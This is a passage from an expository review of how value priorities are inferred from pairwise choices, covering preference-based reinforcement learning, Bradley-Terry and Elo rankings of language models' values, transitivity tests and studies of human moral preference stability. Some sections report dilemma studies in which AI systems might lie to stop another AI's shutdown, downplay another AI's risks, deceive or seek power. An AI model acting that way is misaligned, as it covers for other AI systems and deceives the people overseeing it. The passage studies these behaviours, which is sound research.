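The 2026 conference paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extends the method to trajectories. It uses one reward function per value and computes Bradley-Terry probabilities from summed rewards. The paper builds on preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a system learns several reward functions from comparisons, along with a policy that takes a set of weights as input. Changing the weights changes the policy's behaviour, so one trained system can serve people with different priorities.

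The algorithm starts from a stored set of comparisons and runs a version of the train algorithm until it reproduces the answers reasonably well. It then repeats the following steps:

1. The policy acts in the simulation, using the weights of a randomly chosen group.
2. At regular intervals, a random set of agents compares pairs of trajectories from this recent behaviour. Each agent gives one answer about its overall preference and one about each value.
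3. The algorithm reassigns agents to groups and refits the reward functions and weights.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to suit the new rewards.

At the end, every group has its own weights and a policy that acts on them. The questions are drawn from current behaviour for the same reason as in the loop of Christiano and colleagues. Each agent answers only for itself, so the questions are also easier to answer than those in the existing multi-objective method, which can be about preferences under any combination of weights.

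The paper tested the method on the firefighter simulation and on a simulated car that tries to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy areas (comfort). All the agents who answered questions were simulated. The firefighter task had 15 agents with five different sets of weights among them, and the car task had 28 agents with 14 sets.

The researchers compared the method with two others. The 2025 grouping method received no new questions and trained its policies afterwards. To the existing multi-objective method, the researchers added a step that assigned each agent to the best-fitting of many evenly spaced sets of weights. The table gives averages over ten runs on comparisons kept out of the stored training set. The last column shows the largest loss in total score, across the possible weights, from using the groups' policies instead of reference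 policies trained on the true rewards.

| Task and method | Overall answers reproduced | Single-value answers reproduced | Groups found | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter: new method | 0.968 | 0.959 | 4–5 | 0.17 |
| Firefighter: existing multi-objective method | 0.922 | 0.892 | 2–4 | 1.24 |
| Firefighter: 2025 grouping method | 0.915 | 0.859 | 2 | 46.7 |
| Car: new method | 0.908 | 0.839 | 4–6 | 1.5 |
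| Car: existing multi-objective method | 0.890 | 0.761 | 5–9 | 1.8 |
| Car: 2025 grouping method | 0.771 | 0.695 | 1–5 | 18.6 |

In the firefighter task, the 2025 method reproduced 91.5% of the agents' preferences but produced useless policies. This is strong evidence for asking about current behaviour. It also suggests that learned priorities should not be judged only by how well they predict stored comparisons.

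The new method clearly outperforms the existing multi-objective method in the firefighter task, but only slightly in the car task. There, the gap of 0.018 in overall answers is not much larger than the variation between runs, and the losses varied too much between runs to separate the two methods. The new method also reproduced only 75% of the comparisons about comfort. It could therefore predict what agents preferred overall while often being wrong about which trajectory was more comfortable, so its weights on comfort are hard to trust.

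In some runs, two groups with distinct preferences and different weights ended up with the same policy. In the firefighter task, only 47% of the groups' policies were exactly as good as the reference policies, though most of the others were close. The figure for the existing multi-objective method was 41%.

The number of questions is the main obstacle to using the method with people. According to the settings in the supplement to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' paper, the firefighter experiment asked 11 agents about 300 pairs each, once every 500 steps of a 200,000-step run. That makes 1.3 million pairs, each requiring three answers. At three to five seconds per answer, human respondents would need 3,300 to 5,500 hours in total. The researchers acknowledge that real applications will require fewer questions.

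### When people mean different things by a value

Neither the train study nor the simulations could test the first section's assumption that people nearly agree on what each value means. In the train study, the researchers constructed the single-value comparisons, so the grounding's perfect score on them shows that the networks learned the researchers' rules, but not that passengers share them. In the simulations, every agent used the same true rewards.

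Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* that a description of someone's values must include how that person interprets each value. They give the example of respect at a funeral, which means wearing black in Western cultures and white in Asian ones.

Suppose a mourner who wears white out of respect has a weight of 2 on respect and 1 on saving money. The mourner picks a white outfit over a black one 73% of the time when white costs one unit more, and 95% of the time when it costs one unit less. A researcher who scores black as one unit more respectful than white will infer a weight of −2 on respect, as if the mourner wanted to offend people. If the researcher allows only non-negative weights, the estimated weight on respect is zero, and the weight on saving money falls from 1 to 0.45. A grouping algorithm would then place the mourner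 with people who don't care about respect, although the mourner cares about it twice as much as about money.

Smaller differences in meaning are harder to notice. Some passengers may think of comfort as not having to change trains, and others as not having to wait long for the next one. If the model uses a single comfort score for everybody, these passengers will seem to disagree about how much comfort matters. The weights in the train study also depended heavily on the grounding. When the researchers stopped increasing the penalty for contradicting the single-value comparisons, the single group's weights on time, cost and comfort went from 0, 0 and 0.99 to 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. The share of choices reproduced rose to 89.5%, but the model got the time comparisons wrong more than a third of the time.

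Giving each person a separate grounding would avoid forcing one meaning on everyone, but a weight of 0.6 on comfort would then mean something different for each person, and comparing the weights would make little sense. Lera-Leri and colleagues handle the two kinds of disagreement separately, combining people's interpretations in one step and their priorities in another. In each step, a setting determines how much influence people far from the majority have. If four people give safety a weight of 0.7 and a fifth gives it 0.1, minimising the total disagreement yields 0.7, while minimising the largest disagreement yields 0.4. However, combining interpretations can go wrong in the same way as pooling priorities. If black clothes score 1 on respect in one community and −1 in another of equal size, the average is 0, as though black clothes had nothing to do with respect.

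A researcher can look for such differences by also asking the single-value questions of the people who make the overall comparisons. If separate groundings for two groups predict new single-value answers clearly better than a shared one, the groups' weights are not comparable. The researcher can still compare trade-offs between measured quantities, such as how many francs people would pay to avoid a change of trains, because a franc and a change of trains are the same for everyone.

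## Ranking the values of language models from their choices

Researchers now put similar questions to language models. A model can answer thousands of dilemmas, whereas a person would get tired, and some developers reveal the probability of each answer, which researchers can estimate for people only by repeating the question many times. But a model's answers may also depend on irrelevant details, such as which option comes first. A ranking of a model's values describes the pattern in its choices but doesn't show whether the model cares about anything.

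### From dilemmas to wins

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks 16 values in four steps, using a set of dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas.

1. Write the dilemmas. The researchers started with 1,040 yes-or-no questions from an older safety test, such as whether an AI would lie to prevent another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten dilemmas around each, and the researchers drew 3,000 at random.
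2. Label the values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values that support each action and sorted them into the 16 classes, which the researchers had derived from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.
3. Collect the choices. The tested model must answer "Action 1" or "Action 2" and nothing else.
4. Count the wins. As *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains, a choice is a win for every value behind the chosen action and a loss for every value behind the rejected one.

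A careful designer would also present every dilemma a second time with the options swapped.

The fourth step can credit a value that didn't affect the choice. In one dilemma, a model can either downplay another AI's risks, an action labeled with care and protection, or report them accurately, which is labeled with protection, professionalism and truthfulness. If the model reports the risks, professionalism gets a win even if only truthfulness affected the choice. The regression from the section on fitting would handle this better. It gives each action an alignment score of 1 on the values it carries and 0 on the rest. Protection cancels out because both actions carry it, and dilemmas that separate professionalism from truthfulness determine how much each counts.

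### Win rates, Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry scores

Even when each action represents only one value, the ranking depends on how the researcher counts the model's choices. For example, a model might choose privacy over truthfulness in 60 of 100 dilemmas, truthfulness over creativity in 240 of 300, and privacy over creativity in 12 of 14.

| Value | Wins | Raw win rate | Average of pairwise win rates | Long-run Elo rating | Bradley-Terry strength |
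|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 72 of 114 | 63% | 73% | 1127 | 6 |
| Truthfulness | 280 of 400 | 70% | 60% | 1057 | 4 |
| Creativity | 62 of 314 | 20% | 17% | 816 | 1 |

Truthfulness usually loses to privacy, but it has the highest raw win rate because three quarters of its dilemmas set it against creativity, which it usually beats. The Bradley-Terry strengths account for the opponents each value faced and put privacy first. The example fits the model exactly, since odds of 1.5 and 4 multiply to 6.

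*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) averages the pairwise rates for four broad values, and doing the same here also corrects the order. But the 14 dilemmas between privacy and creativity then determine half of privacy's score, and two values that are never compared have no rate to average.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. All values start with the same rating. After each dilemma, if the ratings gave the winner a probability p of winning, it gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where K sets the step size. The final ratings depend on the order of the dilemmas. For example, if two values start at 1000, K is 32 and each beats the other once, the one that won last ends up about 3 points ahead.

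In the example, privacy should lead truthfulness by 70 points. But with K at 32, the gap after a single pass through the results has a standard deviation of about 75 points, so truthfulness would come out ahead roughly one time in six. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses 10,399 of the dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues generated, deals with this by computing Elo ratings on many resampled versions of the results. A fixed language model doesn't change during a test, unlike a chess player, whose strength changes over the years, so its ratings don't need updating after every comparison. It is simpler to fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the answers at once.

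*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) scores six moral values by how often models chose them. Fairness ranks above sanctity for most of the nine models, yet when the two were paired directly, models chose sanctity 57% of the time on average. Uneven pairings may explain this discrepancy. Care made up 38% of the value labels and sanctity only 3%, so the values were compared with very different mixes of alternatives.

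Some sets of pairings can't produce a full ranking. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tests ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 36 scenarios that cover 12 conflicts between Schwartz's ten values. In these scenarios, power and achievement conflict only with universalism and benevolence, and the other six values conflict only with one another. Because no conflict links the two groups, we can't tell from wins and losses whether a model puts benevolence above security.

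### Which values come out on top

*Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind, based on 472 scenarios in Chinese. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Ernie-Bot-turbo and ChatGLM2-6B chose between two options and rated their certainty from 1 to 3, and the researchers repeated the test with the options swapped. They then ranked moral principles using best-worst scaling and Luce spectral ranking. In the spectral method, an imaginary walker keeps moving from losing items to the items that beat them, and each item's strength is the share of time the walker spends there. Repeating this with the updated strengths converges to the maximum-likelihood fit of Luce's model. GPT-3.5 and Gemini made choices close to those of 30 Chinese university students and leaned towards individualistic principles, while the two Chinese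 models leaned towards collectivist ones.

In Chiu and colleagues' 2025 results, privacy ranked first or second for every developer's flagship model, and creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI that teaches creative writing finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay, although its instructions cover only technical grading. Gemini and DeepSeek reported it to a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did not. Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its ranking, and model size made little difference in most model families.

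Models disagree much less on other dilemmas. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the value-based decisions of ten models on 3,000 real-world dilemmas and found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. People's answers to the same kind of dilemma varied considerably, so the dilemmas alone do not explain the models' agreement.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ranked outcomes instead of values. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average score and amount of noise. The fitted scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

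The researchers also varied quantities, such as the number of lives saved in different countries, to estimate exchange rates. They report that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A ratio that large need not come from a strong preference. The calculation assumes that a good's score grows with the logarithm of its quantity, so if quantity has only a weak effect on a model's choices, a small difference in score between countries produces a large ratio. For example, suppose that saving ten times as many lives raises the score by 0.46, and that the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. A model that chooses to save lives in Japan over the same number in the United States 63% of the time then has an exchange rate of ten to one.

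### Do the rankings predict other behaviour?

A model's statements about its values are a poor guide to its choices in dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each 1,200 questions of the form "Which is more important to uphold?", covering every pair of values in both orders. The rankings from these answers correlated at −0.12 and −0.32 with the rankings from the dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their answers but first in their dilemma choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* also reports only a weak link between the values models state and those they act on.

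Chiu and colleagues tested whether the dilemma rankings carry over to other behaviour by comparing them with scores on HarmBench, which measures whether models comply with harmful requests such as help with cybercrime. Across 28 models, those with higher ratings for privacy, truthfulness and respect tended to behave more safely (correlations of 0.51, 0.43 and 0.40), while those with higher ratings for sustainability, learning and care tended to behave less safely (−0.55, −0.49 and −0.48).

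Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 16 values at the 5% level, so finding six suggests a real link. But the test probably overstates the evidence, because many of the 28 models belong to the same families. The ratings also trade off against each other, so a model that rates privacy higher must rate something else lower. Even the correlation for sustainability accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the models' safety ranks.

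The same study reports that actions linked to truthfulness are 78% less likely to involve seeking power, while actions linked to care are 69% more likely to involve deception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the value labels and the risk labels to these actions, so the figures partly reflect how the dilemmas were built. HarmBench is the more independent test.

Mazeika and colleagues checked their scores against the models' answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models picked the option with their highest fitted score more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the scores reflect more than how models answer two-option questions, although both tests use hypothetical situations.

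### Do the choices form a ranking?

Elo and Bradley-Terry scores produce an order even when the choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, therefore tested whether models' moral judgments are transitive.

The researchers used seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They used one-sentence vignettes that earlier researchers had validated with people, each describing a violation of one principle. For example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), or the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty). The researchers sorted the vignettes into six blocks by severity, with one vignette per principle in each block. Each block therefore has 21 pairs. Each model chose from every pair in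 both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model.

The study ran from January to April 2026 on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers asked each model which of two situations was morally worse and told it to answer "1" or "2". They recorded the probability the model gave to each digit instead of repeating the question. They left out Claude because Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities.

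They applied three tests to each set. The weakest requires a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. A stricter version raises this to 90%. The third requires that the choices could come from a mixture of rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each choice. Choices can pass the first test and fail this one. If a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, every ranking in the mixture must put x as worse than z, so the model can't judge x worse than z only half the time.

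| Sets passed, of 12 | One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |

No model passed any test in all 12 sets. Wasson and colleagues conclude that only GPT-5.2 came close to having the structure that a test of moral competence requires. They also conclude that researchers should establish that a ranking exists before asking whether it is a good one. Passing the tests would not prove that a model weighs moral values, since a process without any moral content can also produce a ranking.

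The failures are less severe than they look in the table, because a set fails if even one of its 35 trios of principles forms a cycle. The paper lists cycles in 39 of 2,100 trios, or about 2%, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. GPT-5.2 failed twice, both times on the same trio in the same block. The overall rate is broadly in line with Mazeika and colleagues, who found cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled trios for the largest models. Even at a rate of 1%, about 30% of sets with 35 trios would contain a cycle if cycles occurred independently.

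The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone choice models both describe mixtures of rankings, so neither can exactly fit the 47 sets that failed the mixture test. But the test is very strict when it uses exact probabilities. A language model that chooses x over y and y over z 99% of the time, and x over z 95% of the time, fails it even though its ranking is obvious.

The effect of presentation order is more worrying. Swapping the vignettes changed the ranking or the list of violations for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In one block, 18 of the 21 pairs in Grok's ranking changed order, because Grok favoured the same position whichever vignette was there. If the vignettes follow a fixed sequence and the earlier one in each pair always appears first, a model that always answers "1" will even appear to rank them perfectly in that sequence.

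When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, every model except Llama passed the first and third tests. These four models put physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact. For example, Gemini's average passed the mixture test although none of its 12 sets did. Averaging moves probabilities towards 50%, where both tests are easy to pass. A model that always answered "1" would average exactly 50% on every pair and pass both.

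The paper also states that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets. That holds for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but in the paper's table, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking for both orders of the fourth block. Part of the agreement between models may come from the vignettes, since people rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations in every block.

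### Dilemmas that get worse step by step

Wu and colleagues studied whether a model's value rankings stay the same as a dilemma intensifies. In their example, a person who needs money finds a wallet. A stranger who seems unfamiliar with the wallet then claims it, and finally threatens the finder with a knife. GPT-4o wrote the dataset's 3,302 dilemmas, which have five steps each and were filtered by hand. At each step, the model sees the earlier steps and its own previous choices.

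For most of the nine models, care came first overall, followed by fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty and loyalty. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose fairness about 53% of the time at the first step and 68% at the last, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate for sanctity fell from 52% to 42%. The paper reports large shifts in rank, such as Gemini's move from eighth to second on fairness, but these ranks compare the nine models on one value rather than the six values within one model. Head-to-head rates are better evidence of reversals. Llama-3-70B chose loyalty over sanctity 22% of the time at the first step and 59% at the last, while its rate for authority over liberty fell from 62% to 33%.

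These reversals don't show that the model's priority weights changed. The last step has different options from the first, with more at stake, and someone with fixed weights, like the driver in the first section, will also choose differently when the amounts change. The labels record which value each action promotes but not how much, so we can't tell from the data whether the reversals came from different weights or different amounts.

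Wu and colleagues also describe the models' preferences as non-transitive. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity over fairness 57%, and care over fairness 52%. These choices still form a ranking, with care first and fairness last, but they violate the stronger rule that odds multiply, which predicts 66% for care over fairness. Since each pair of values appeared in different dilemmas, the gap is unsurprising and only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that the models merely imitate patterns in their training data.

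### Option order, labels and the sample of dilemmas

Sensitivity to order and wording is a problem for every study here. Chiu and colleagues always listed taking the action first and refraining second, so a model that tends to refrain would lower the rating of any value that usually favours acting. When Liu and colleagues asked whether something was moral and then whether its negation was, the models' judgments were consistent for only 53% to 84% of terms. Repeating the same prompt doesn't test for either kind of sensitivity. According to *GYROval* (2026), the only reliability evidence for DailyDilemmas, an earlier set of 1,360 dilemmas, is that GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied by about one choice in 100 over five repeats.

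Researchers can estimate and correct for a model's constant preference for one position by asking each question in both orders. Suppose a model picks privacy over care 90% of the time when privacy comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average, 0.90, measures the model's preference for privacy and corresponds to choosing it 71% of the time without a position effect. Half their difference, 1.30, measures the effect of being listed first. Mazeika and colleagues swap the options and pool the answers, which would give 65% here and would make a model that always picks the first option look indifferent. Analyzing the two orders separately distinguishes such a model from an indifferent one, and rephrasing the questions can test the effect of wording in the same way.

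Another objection is that a language model usually assigns the value labels, so the ranking may reflect the labeller's idea of each value. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had two people rate the labels for 150 dilemmas. The average rating was 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the value strongly supports the action. This shows that the labels were mostly plausible, but they may still have been incomplete.

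Wu and colleagues used the majority label from three models and let people decide when all three disagreed. The labellers differed considerably on rarer values such as sanctity, which GLM-4-Plus assigned to 881 actions and DeepSeek-V3 to 1,325. Both of these labellers were also among the models tested. A stronger check would be to ask the tested model to compare actions on one value at a time, such as which is more truthful, and to recompute the ranking with another labeller.

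A ranking may hold only for the dilemmas in the sample. In the study by Chiu and colleagues, justice ranked an average of 6.9 places higher across ten models when it concerned people than when it concerned other AI systems, while communication ranked 6.3 places lower. The number of options also matters. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) found that when models choosing how to act in a dilemma had four options instead of two, their choices shifted away from truthfulness, care and justice towards wisdom, cooperation and adaptability. People's choices shifted in the same direction.

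Chiu and colleagues' rankings were fairly consistent across five common settings, such as healthcare and education. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.76 and GPT-4o scored 0.69. Their stated values were less consistent across five phrasings, scoring 0.55 and 0.63. But the same model wrote all these dilemmas from the same 1,040 questions. A better test would fit the ranking to one set of dilemmas and use it to predict choices in a set written by different people.

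## When no single priority ordering fits the answers

Fitting software returns a weight for every value even when no single priority ordering fits the answers. If the answers come from people who disagree, the weights may not describe any of them. One person's answers may also not fit a single ordering, because the person wavers or decides in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce.

### The same question on ten days

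The simplest check is to ask the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this in the kidney-allocation study mentioned earlier, which ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs in each session were repeated every time, but the researchers shuffled the positions of the patients and their attributes to make the pairs harder to recognise. The first of two studies described patients by four attributes and the second by five. The researchers analysed only people who had given at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

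When a pair was repeated, people departed from their own usual choice about 1% of the time if almost everybody favoured the same patient, and 10 to 14% of the time on average if people were divided over the pair (the wider range quoted earlier is from the paper's abstract). Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Misclicks explain little of this, because people in that study had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

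Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives different answers to the same question on two occasions 24% of the time. A single retest would therefore fail more often than the 14% rate suggests.

People reversed their usual choice more often when the two patients had similar total scores under the person's own fitted weights. On the divisive pairs in the second study, consistency and the gap in total score had a correlation of 0.54. Haste doesn't seem to cause the reversals, since people took longer over them (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one of the pairs). The number of attributes to compare doesn't seem to cause them either, since people were 99% consistent on one pair that differed on all five.

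The Bradley-Terry model predicts these reversals. A person who makes their usual choice 86% of the time has log-odds of 1.8 for that choice, which is an ordinary close call, so reversals on such pairs are not evidence against a stable priority ordering. They are still a practical problem because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls also reveal the most about how a person decides.

The researchers then fitted a separate logistic regression to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 77.7%. People's choices thus seem only slightly more similar between their own sessions than to other people's choices, although the comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all of each person's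 sessions and so contained less sampling error.

For a simulated respondent who applied a fixed rule without mistakes, models fitted to different sessions agreed on 89.3% of pairs. About 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore arise even if that person were perfectly consistent, because 60 answers are too few to determine the model precisely. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But a person with constant weights and ordinary choice noise would also fall short of 89.3%. A fairer baseline would simulate each respondent from their own fitted weights, including the noise in their choices.

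### Change of mind or noise?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight attributes and 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, least often when seven of the eight attributes favoured the same patient. A rate of 20% is high for this design, because some people answered each repeated pair only six times, and even someone who chose by coin toss would depart from their more frequent answer only 34% of the time on average over six answers.

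Sessions further apart in time agreed less, which wouldn't happen if people's answers varied only through noise, though the correlation was only −0.12. The clearest sign of change came from the 153 people whose answers and fitted weights were both relatively unstable. A model trained on one of their sessions predicted later answers less accurately as more questions went by, and this trend was significant for three of the four sessions used for training. Keswani and colleagues also report that the importance these people gave to each attribute shifted increasingly over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74). This is weaker evidence because their measure adds up the changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only grow, even for someone who merely answers noisily.

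Other people came to rely more on their most important attributes. They may have worked out what matters to them, in which case a researcher should give the latest answers more weight. Or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. Repeating a few pairs at the start and end of every session would also help, because fatigue should build up within a session and wear off by the next, whereas a change of mind should last.

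### Choices that go round in a circle

Some people choose consistently but not by adding up weighted values. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people who compare two kidney patients by counting how many attributes favour each one. Suppose someone compares the following three patients this way, counting more years to gain, more dependants and a longer wait in a patient's favour.

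| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependants | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| c | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Patient a beats b on life-years and dependants, b beats c on life-years and waiting time, and c beats a on dependants and waiting time. The person therefore prefers a to b, b to c and c to a every time. A Bradley-Terry model that scores each patient independently of the comparison gives all three the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance for every choice. Perfectly repeatable answers with predictions near 50% are a sign of this problem.

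A single cycle is weak evidence that no single ordering fits, because noise also produces cycles. If a leads b by 1 in log-strength and b leads c by 1, one answer to each of the three pairs will form a cycle about 13% of the time. But the Bradley-Terry model also implies that the two possible cycles are equally likely, at 6.4% each here. This holds for any strengths, because the probability of either cycle is the product of the three strengths divided by the product of their three pairwise sums.

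A researcher can therefore ask many people to compare the same trio and count the cycles in each direction. If most of the cycles run the same way, Bradley-Terry noise doesn't explain them. The test works even when people disagree, because under Bradley-Terry the two directions are equally likely for each person. In Jacoby's study of value names, about 30% of people had cycles or ties in their majority choices, but that figure doesn't show whether the cycles had a common direction.

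When somebody's choices form a cycle, the researcher can show them all three choices and ask whether they want to change any. If they don't, no ranking of the options fits their choices, but the researcher may still be able to report something about their values. The person in the example treats the three attributes as equally important and ignores the size of each difference.

### Large trade-offs and changing contexts

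For a person who weights two values at 2 and 1, the first option leads by 1 whether the options differ by (1, −1) or (3, −5). The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that the person will choose the first option 73% of the time in both cases. But in the second case, that choice means giving up five units of the second value for three of the first, and many people would be less sure of their answer. If they chose the first option only 58% of the time, the log-odds would be a third as large, as if the choice noise had tripled.

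Preference noise, described earlier, would have this effect. Keswani and colleagues found more reversals on pairs with several attributes on each side, but the options in such pairs are also likely to be closer in total score. A cleaner test would use pairs with the same predicted difference in total score but different amounts at stake. If answers are noisier for larger trade-offs, the researcher can let the model's noise scale increase with the amounts.

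The weight a person gives to one feature can also depend on the option's other features. One participant analysed by Cousins and colleagues considered the years of life gained only for patients without dependants. They also cared a lot about whether a patient had any dependants, but much less about whether there were one or two. A logistic regression correctly found that dependants and drinking mattered most to this participant, but missed both patterns. Its single weight on life-years falls between a positive weight for patients without dependants and roughly zero for the others.

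The setting of a question can have a similar effect, as with freedom and safety during a pandemic. In either case, the researcher can fit separate weights for each context and check whether they predict new answers better than one shared set. If they do, reporting an ordering for each context is more accurate than reporting an average.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains that some people will not trade a value they hold sacred for anything else, and that a weighted sum can only approximate this refusal with extreme weights.

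### Separate tallies for each option

That paper, by Bailey Flanigan and Michelle Si, starts from the idea that a person can hold several values without having settled how to trade them off. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two options' total scores. Flanigan and Si instead keep a tally of the evidence for each option. With weights that sum to 1, and dᵢ as the first option's lead on value i, the tallies are

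tally for the first option = sum of wᵢdᵢ over the values where dᵢ is positive,
tally for the second option = sum of wᵢ|dᵢ| over the values where dᵢ is negative.

Subtracting the second tally from the first gives the usual lead in total score. Adding them measures how much is at stake. If the sum is below a threshold, neither option has much in its favour and the person is indifferent. If the sum is above the threshold but the lead is a small fraction of the sum, the person is in conflict. Otherwise they have a clear preference.

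The table gives three examples for a person who weights two values equally. It uses a threshold of 0.25 for the amount at stake and requires a lead of at least 25% of that amount for a clear preference.

| Difference between options | Tally for first | Tally for second | Amount at stake | Lead | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Indifferent |
| (0.4, −0.2) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Prefers first |
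| (0.9, −0.7) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 | In conflict |

The lead is 0.10 in every row, so a Bradley-Terry model predicts the same answers for all three pairs. At the noise level Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, it predicts that 73% of answers will favor the first option. In their examples, a person is indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but conflicted about whether it hits their mother or a thousand strangers.

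Evidence that real indecision works this way is limited. McElfresh and colleagues' conflict model was not the best fit for any participant, but it required only that neither patient be better on every attribute. Flanigan and Si's definition of conflict also requires that a lot be at stake on both sides and that one option lead only slightly. Their definition is closer to a mixture of two models that did better in the McElfresh study. In one, people hesitate because the patients are too similar, and in the other, because both are strong candidates.

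### Values that apply to many decisions at once

A person may also care about the combined effect of many decisions. Flanigan and Si study people who are helping to choose the rule an automated system will use to decide many cases. Someone might want the rule to distribute benefits in fair proportions, and no single case shows whether it does.

In a version of one of their examples, a city awards one grant in spring and one in autumn, each to district a or district b. A resident thinks district a should receive 60% of the grants and district b 40%. The resident's score for a rule is minus the sum of the squared differences between each district's actual and target shares.

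| Spring grant | Autumn grant | Share for a | Resident's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 100% | −0.32 |
| a | b | 50% | −0.02 |
| b | a | 50% | −0.02 |
| b | b | 0% | −0.72 |

The resident wants each district to get one grant, but a survey asks only which district should get the spring grant. If the autumn grant goes to b, choosing a for spring improves the score by 0.70. If the autumn grant goes to a, choosing b for spring improves it by 0.30. A resident who doesn't know where the autumn grant will go and averages over the two possibilities leans towards a by 0.20. By the same reasoning, they also favour a for the autumn grant.

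A researcher who takes these answers at face value will conclude that *a* should get both grants, which scores −0.32 instead of −0.02. The Bradley-Terry model fits the answers perfectly, so the researcher can't detect the mistake from the data.

If the resident's target is 50% for each district, the two improvements are equal and cancel out, so the concern for equal shares has no effect on the answers. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can never determine the weight of a value that cancels like this. In another of their examples, a person gives 90% of the weight to whoever is worst off and 10% to their own family. The concern for the worst off cancels out, so the learner detects only the concern for family and recommends giving everything to the relative. That rule scores 0.10, while the best rule scores 0.95 and the worst 0.

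When values of this kind don't cancel out, they can produce cycles or other answers that no set of weights can reproduce. Apparent inconsistency may therefore come from the questions rather than the person.

The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare whole sets of decisions, such as one grant for each district against both grants for one district. Researchers who compare complete routes instead of single road segments take a similar approach. Flanigan and Si also suggest asking people to describe their values in words, translating each value into a formula, and using the formulas to interpret each person's comparisons. They have not tested this, and it would not help with values that cancel completely, because the answers contain no information about them.

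The same paper proves that none of these complications arise, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, if each value favours an option by the same amount whatever happens in other cases, both thresholds are zero so that the person is never undecided, and the noise follows a logistic curve. If the noise follows a bell curve instead, the model reduces to Thurstone's. Both results hold for any number of values. The first condition is plausible for a driver choosing routes but doubtful for a hospital allocating kidneys, where people may care about how different groups of patients fare over the years.

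### What happens when undecided people must choose

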